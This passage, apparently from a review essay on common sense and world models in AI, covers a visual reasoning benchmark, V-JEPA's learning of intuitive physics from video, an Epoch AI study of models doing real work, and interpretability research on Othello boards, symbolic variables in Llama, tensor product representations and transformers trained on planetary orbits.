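|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and causes | Where did this traveller enter the scene? | 97.0% | 58.2% | 44.0% | 43.3% |
| Physics and space | Would two more books fit on this shelf? | 94.9% | 53.6% | 44.9% | 37.5% |
| Social understanding | Are these people visitors or crew? | 89.1% | 46.1% | 34.8% | 40.0% |
| Patterns and consequences | If the shaft turns, does the cage around it turn too? | 89.2% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 48.4% |

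The models answered in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 checked each answer against a list of required points. Two models from other companies gave nearly the same grades. Without the pictures, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6 percent, so the text of the questions is not enough to answer most of them.

Part of the difference between people and models comes from how the test was built. Reviewers removed any question on which they could not all agree, which left 522 of the original 3,466. People are bound to score highly on questions selected this way. The filtering is a reasonable way to remove ambiguity, but it means that the human score of 93.1 percent doesn't measure how often people read scenes correctly in general. For social questions, the "right" answer is the one the annotators agreed on, and Guo and colleagues accept that annotators from similar backgrounds might share assumptions that other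 people don't. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a gap of 40 points. Unlike Kelly and colleagues, Guo and colleagues don't describe choosing questions because models had failed them.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failures by cause. In 53 percent, the model misread something visible, such as which way a person was facing or whether a car was small enough for a gap. In 41 percent, it failed to infer something the picture didn't show directly, such as a motive or the number of objects hidden behind others. In only 5 percent did it get the facts right but draw the wrong conclusion. The first two causes are hard to separate, because people see better when they know what to look for. Someone who knows that mechanics open access panels is more likely to notice that the panels are open.

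Guo and colleagues found that models did better on a subset of 388 tasks when they could use software tools, for example to zoom in on details or look at more frames of a video. Claude Opus 5 went from 30.8 to 51.3 percent, and the best combination, with GPT-6 Astra, reached 59.3 percent. The tools reduced most types of error, but not errors involving depth. The models still often took overlapping objects in a picture to be at the same distance, and enlarging the picture doesn't correct that.

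These results bear on the claim that common sense and abstraction share a source. With OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra had worked out the rules of unfamiliar games almost perfectly, often in fewer moves than people. So it can build a model of a small artificial world, yet it can still misjudge a flag. Either the two abilities are more separate than the claim suggests, or GPT-6 Astra has a general ability to build such models but often can't get the facts it needs from a picture. The large share of perceptual errors favours the second explanation, but that explanation can't account for the 41 percent in which the missing information was never visible.

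The gap may also close quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 53.6 percent, a large improvement over the 30.0 percent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Guo and colleagues' published results do not include Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Learning physics by watching

A language model that also accepts pictures learns about the physical world largely through text. LeCun and others expect better results from networks that learn from video. In 2016, Lake and colleagues doubted that a network trained on video would learn about objects and forces in a way that applied to new kinds of scenes.

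Garrido and colleagues (2025), a group at Meta that included LeCun, tested a network called V-JEPA that had learned from ordinary videos with parts masked out. V-JEPA doesn't try to fill in the missing pixels. It converts the visible part of a video into a set of numbers, called an encoding, and predicts the encoding of the missing part. The error in that prediction can then serve as a measure of surprise:

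$$\text{surprise} = \lVert \text{predicted encoding} - \text{actual encoding} \rVert$$

The test uses the same logic as the infant studies. The network receives two similar videos, one of which is physically impossible. For example, an object goes behind a screen and is no longer there when the screen moves away. On a benchmark called IntPhys, V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98 percent of the pairs, against 50 percent for guessing. Networks that predicted pixels, and language models that could take video, scored much closer to chance. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on only one week of video did better than chance.

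V-JEPA has no built-in concept of objects, so its expectation that objects persist must have come from learning to predict. That counts against the idea that a machine needs core knowledge from the start. But the same network scored only 66 and 62 percent on two other tests and had trouble with events that depend on exact interactions, such as collisions.

IntPhys 2, which another Meta group published later in 2025, uses more complex and realistic scenes. Most of the models tested performed close to chance, while people were nearly perfect. Lake and colleagues were too pessimistic about whether networks could learn anything of this kind from video, but the evidence from 2025 supports their doubt that networks could handle new kinds of scene.

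Kang and colleagues (2024) had studied the same problem by training video generators on simulations of moving and colliding shapes, where they controlled everything the network saw and knew the physics exactly. The generators were almost perfect in situations like those in training, and they improved on new combinations of familiar elements as the training data became more varied. But when an object moved at a speed outside the training range, they tended to imitate the most similar training example instead of applying a general law. This behavior is close to the lookup table in Chollet's argument, whereas a program that calculated motion from velocity would work at any speed.

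Such networks can still be useful without learning general laws. Assran and colleagues (2025) trained a larger version, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robots. It guided robot arms to pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not seen, by predicting the results of possible movements. V-JEPA 2 plans with a world model, as EMPA and the code world models do, but its model is a network with no symbolic program.

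Language models still have trouble with some of these judgments. In Guo and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered only 22 percent of the questions about whether someone could reach something, even with maximum reasoning effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 answered 59 percent correctly. Such a large gap between two leading models suggests that the weakness depends on how a model is trained and is not a fixed limit of neural networks.

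### Ordinary work

Most tests of common sense consist of short questions with one right answer. At work, people also have to decide which questions to ask and when an answer is good enough. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, staff at the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor would in an analysis of a data centre.

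GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of the employee standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Astra was far ahead in *Humanity's First Exam*, so consistency on easy questions is evidently a poor guide to the quality of longer work.

In their research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at the first approach that worked. They had trouble identifying which findings were important, and they rated their own work above better work by people.

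Some of this resembles the car-wash problem. The question gives the distance to the car wash but not the location of the car, which matters more. In a research project, too, the most noticeable result may not be the one that matters, and the instructions can't list everything a sensible colleague would consider. In both cases the model needs to judge what matters by the purpose of the task.

However, most adults could not do Epoch's work either. Recognising an important finding about data centres takes expertise as well as common sense, and Epoch's grades do not separate the two. The failures could also come from training that rewards finishing a task more than questioning the result. These failures are much better evidence about whether AI can replace a researcher than about whether it has a causal model of everyday life.

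## What is found inside trained networks

To find out whether a network has a model of a situation or just many shortcuts, researchers examine its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input.

In probing, researchers train a much simpler model, called a probe, to predict some property from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain the information. But the network may never use it, or a powerful probe may have computed the property itself. In an intervention, researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. Researchers can also train the network briefly on a related task, called fine-tuning, and see how it generalises. A network that predicts orbits using gravity should soon learn to calculate gravitational forces, while one that only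 extends the curve may not.

### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns to place black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A player therefore needs to know the current colours of the discs to tell which moves are legal, and these colours depend on the whole game so far.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares played, with no board, colours or rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02 percent when the researchers removed all games starting with a chosen one of the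 four possible opening moves from the training data.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations. The best probe misclassified 1.7 percent of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network misclassified more than 25 percent, so the probe was detecting something the network had learned. Next, the researchers altered the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using the information the probe had detected.

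These probes were small networks themselves. A linear probe, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, was wrong about at least 20 percent of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. If the mover's discs count as +1 and the opponent's as −1, and black's turn counts as +1 and white's as −1, then a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. Linear probes for color made errors because a weighted sum can't calculate that product. Linear probes that reported each disc's owner were accurate. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, since the researchers may have looked for it in the wrong form.

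Later work has mostly confirmed that these networks encode the state of the board. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, could read it even from a single-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticises the earlier probing methods, but its tests on seven kinds of language model support that conclusion.

It is less clear how the network works out the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes two steps: the network updates its board, then uses it to predict legal moves. The network might have hundreds of separate rules for trapping discs, each for a few particular squares, whereas a programmer would write one rule and apply it to every line of squares. A 2024 study by jylin04 and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics", and Nikankin and colleagues used the same phrase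 that year for how a language model does arithmetic. The two descriptions of the Othello network are compatible, because local rules can keep an accurate board up to date. But such a network would have a model of the current position without a general model of the game.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello rely on the board position when they learn a new task. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned networks on a hundred labelled examples at a time. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should give the same answer for all of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored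 0.71 and 0.84, so training on the game had not improved either score.

When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board, the predicted boards were often wrong but still had exactly the right legal moves. This fits the original probing results, where an error rate of 1.7 percent per square means about one wrong square per board. Before fine-tuning, the networks were trained only to predict moves, and they seem to have learned as much of the board as that required.

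### Words as variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined a full-sized language model, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, as it completed patterns like these:

```
rule ABA:   dog cup dog    lamp sky lamp    tree ink ...    (answer: tree)
rule ABB:   cup dog dog    sky lamp lamp    ink tree ...    (answer: tree)
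```

The words were random, so associations between them could not help, but Llama still got 95 percent right. Marcus and colleagues used patterns of this kind in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants, and researchers have since cited such patterns as evidence that people process symbols.

The correct answer to both prompts is "tree". Yang and colleagues took the activations at the last word of each complete example in the second prompt and copied them into the first. If these activations represented particular words, Llama should still answer "tree". If they represented the variable B, Llama should now treat the first prompt as following the rule ABB and answer "ink". Llama's preference shifted towards "ink".

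Yang and colleagues traced the process through three groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another:

1. In early layers, some heads compare the words within each example and mark the last one as an A or a B.
2. In middle layers, others use the sequence of variables to predict which variable comes next.
3. In later layers, a third group finds the word that fills this variable in the unfinished example.

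When the researchers disabled the most important heads in any one group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost none were left.

This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn said a mind must do, although the rule is very simple. The variables also kept traces of the particular words, so they were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest such traces may explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

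Llama's designers did not build in variables, so something in its training must have produced them. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on similar patterns, then tried to switch each network from one rule to the other by changing its activations. Networks trained on 200 examples gave the other rule's answer in close to 0 percent of attempts, and those trained on 100,000 did so in 100 percent. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the rate was 5 percent for networks trained on two rules and 95 percent for networks trained on ten. A plain network with no attention heads also reached 100 percent when its training was varied enough.

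The networks trained on two rules and 100 words got at least 95 percent of answers right on the ordinary test, even though the intervention hardly ever worked on them. Li and Webb conclude that these networks relied on simple word statistics, and found that much longer training eventually gave them variables too. Some networks had trained on data in which each word appeared only as an A or only as a B. Of these, the networks with a small vocabulary failed when the researchers swapped the roles.

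The variety of the data therefore mattered more than the design of the network. This is evidence against the view that networks need built-in symbols, but the training data came from explicit rules. The small networks also reproduced only the first of Llama's three stages and applied the rule to new words differently than Llama did.

### Two fillers and two roles

To represent a sentence, a network needs more than a single variable, because it has to keep track of which word goes where. Networks represent a sentence as lists of numbers, called vectors. If a network only added up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same total.

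Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990, the tensor product representation. It pairs each element, called a filler, with its position, called a role. It multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, and adds up the resulting grids. Suppose that cats are (1, 2), dogs are (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes

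$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

"Dogs chase cats" gives a different grid, with rows (4, 2) and (3, −1). The words are also easy to recover. We can find the subject of the first sentence by multiplying each row of its grid by the subject role, entry by entry, then adding the products and halving the sum. The top row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for cats. Doing the same with the object role gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs.

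McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, allow one more step, which mixes the numbers in the grid with fixed weights *W* and adds a constant *b*. If *f<sub>i</sub>* and *r<sub>i</sub>* are the vectors for each filler and its role, the whole representation is

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

After this step the numbers may look meaningless to a person, but the structure is still there.

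The researchers replaced trained networks' encodings with formulas of this kind, fitting the vectors and weights to each network. Networks that reversed lists of letters still got at least 99.98 percent of answers correct with the right formula, but did very badly with one that ignored the order of the letters. The researchers also tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language. Replacing its encodings of the problem in all 25 layers lowered its average accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

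The researchers edited individual terms of the sum. Given −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the code for 3 in its position and added the code for 8 there, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. These edits worked 98 percent of the time. The average success rate over 31 types of edit, including moving whole clauses within a sentence, was 90 percent.

A network could have a separate code for every pairing of word and position, such as "cats as subject". Such a network would not be systematic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. To test for this, McCoy and colleagues fitted formulas to the network's codes after leaving out certain pairings. In most cases, the formulas still predicted the codes for those pairings far better than separate codes would allow. Arithmetic in GPT-OSS was an exception.

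The main limitation is that the researchers had to supply the roles. For GPT-OSS, they wrote a procedure for each task that labelled every part of the input with its role, such as the second letter in the list called *x*. The results show that a symbolic description fits the network's encodings and that the network relies on those encodings, but they don't show how the network produces them.

Such encodings also don't guarantee that a network can handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues cite Kim and Linzen (2020), in which networks that had seen the word "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that a network may develop systematic codes only for combinations it has seen in training. That could explain why networks with this kind of structure still fail some tests of composition.

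### Planets without gravity

Orbits are a better test than sentences of whether a network learns hidden causes, because text already contains a sentence's structure but a list of a planet's positions does not contain the forces on it. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted each planet's next position almost perfectly, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

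They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. The researchers took five samples of solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described the predictions in each. It found five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and three did not include distance at all. According to one, the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), so moving a planet twice as far from its sun would make no difference. In reality, it would cut the force to a quarter. A simple comparison model that received the true masses and positions led to the correct law every time.

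Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. That may be reading too much into the formulas, since searching for a formula that fits bad predictions could easily produce a different odd one each time. The poor predictions alone show that whatever the network had learned about orbits did not help it learn about forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the format of the position data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more similar than those of distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points. A network with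 such a poor map can't measure distance accurately, so it can hardly find a law that depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. If *x<sub>t</sub>* is the planet's position now and *a* is the acceleration due to gravity, then after a short time Δ*t* its position is approximately

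$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a(x_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. Someone who knows about gravity can therefore predict the next position from just two earlier ones. Someone who can see a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them, as Kepler did, and use it to predict the next. The table shows how well linear probes could read each kind of quantity from the networks.

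| Positions the network could see | Force (*R*<sup>2</sup>) | Shape of the ellipse (*R*<sup>2</sup>) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks that were given more positions also made better predictions, so nothing in ordinary training favoured Newton's approach over Kepler's. An ellipse is a compact and accurate model of an orbit, but it doesn't explain why planets move as they do, and it would be of little use for modelling a spacecraft that is firing its engines.

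The reply weakens the original result as evidence against deep learning in general, but doesn't overturn it. Liu and colleagues probed their two-position network but did not intervene on it or fine-tune it, so they did not show that it would pass the test the original network failed. All their planets orbited a sun of the same mass, which made the force easier to work out. Their network learned Newton's approach only when they restricted its input. This supports the argument that learners need the right prior assumptions, although "the recent past is enough" is a far less specific assumption than a language of forces and masses.

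### Are the symbols really there?

Griffiths and colleagues reassess three abilities that researchers had long taken as evidence for symbols in the mind: combining familiar parts, producing endless new structures, and learning quickly from little data. Some of them, such as Griffiths and Lake, built symbolic models of the mind, and others, such as McCoy and Webb, study what networks contain. Networks now show all three abilities to some degree. For example, about 67 percent of the sentences written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, have a grammatical structure that appears nowhere in its training data. But the match with human abilities is imperfect. Misspellings or unusual capital letters can still change how a model responds to a dangerous request, and language models trained on only as many words as a child hears are much less capable.

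Griffiths and colleagues' argument that such abilities are no longer evidence for symbols in the mind depends on what the networks contain. If Llama completes patterns by using variables, its success isn't evidence that a mind could do so without them. Yang and colleagues therefore see their results as partly vindicating Fodor and Pylyshyn. Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks may use variables, and call for more research on how networks work inside.

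McCoy and colleagues set out three ways to interpret the evidence, which have different consequences for deep learning and for program induction.

On the **eliminative view**, networks succeed without symbols, and symbolic theories are at best rough summaries of what the networks do. Critics would then be right that deep learning doesn't acquire explicit structured models but wrong that it needs them, and program induction would be unnecessary as a remedy. The collections of heuristics fit this view, but the interventions on Llama and GPT-OSS are hard to explain if symbols play no part.

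Another possibility is that a network can reason like a symbol system only by implementing one. Any network that reasons this way would then disprove the claim that deep learning can't acquire structured models. Structured models would still be the right goal, but training would be another way to reach it. The case for program induction would depend on whether it needs less data, costs less or is easier to check.

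**Symbols approximated.** McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's 1988 view that networks only approximate symbol systems. They point out that their edits to GPT-OSS usually worked but sometimes failed. They also trained a separate network to reconstruct complicated sentences from GPT-OSS's encoding of the full stop at the end. It was right 71 percent of the time with the real encodings and 96 percent with those computed by the formula, as would be expected if the formula were a cleaner copy of the same structure. Part of that gain may arise simply because the formula receives every word of the sentence, while GPT-OSS may have lost some by the time it reaches the full stop.

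On the third view, which fits the evidence best, deep learning does acquire structure, but the structure may be inexact and limited to what the training data required. This view also leaves a role for programs, because a network that can roughly represent a rule could write it as code and let a computer apply it exactly. GPT-4 did much the same when it used code to count through a shuffled alphabet. The remedy would then be to give networks programs as tools, rather than to replace gradual weight adjustment with a search for programs.

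All this evidence comes from board games, word patterns, short formal tasks and simulated planets. Outside researchers also need a model's weights to do this work, so these studies don't cover closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose notes on the ARC games looked much like symbolic models. A comparable experiment on common sense would be to find where a model represents the car's location in the car-wash question, change the activations so that they represent the car as already at the car wash, and see whether the model now recommends walking.
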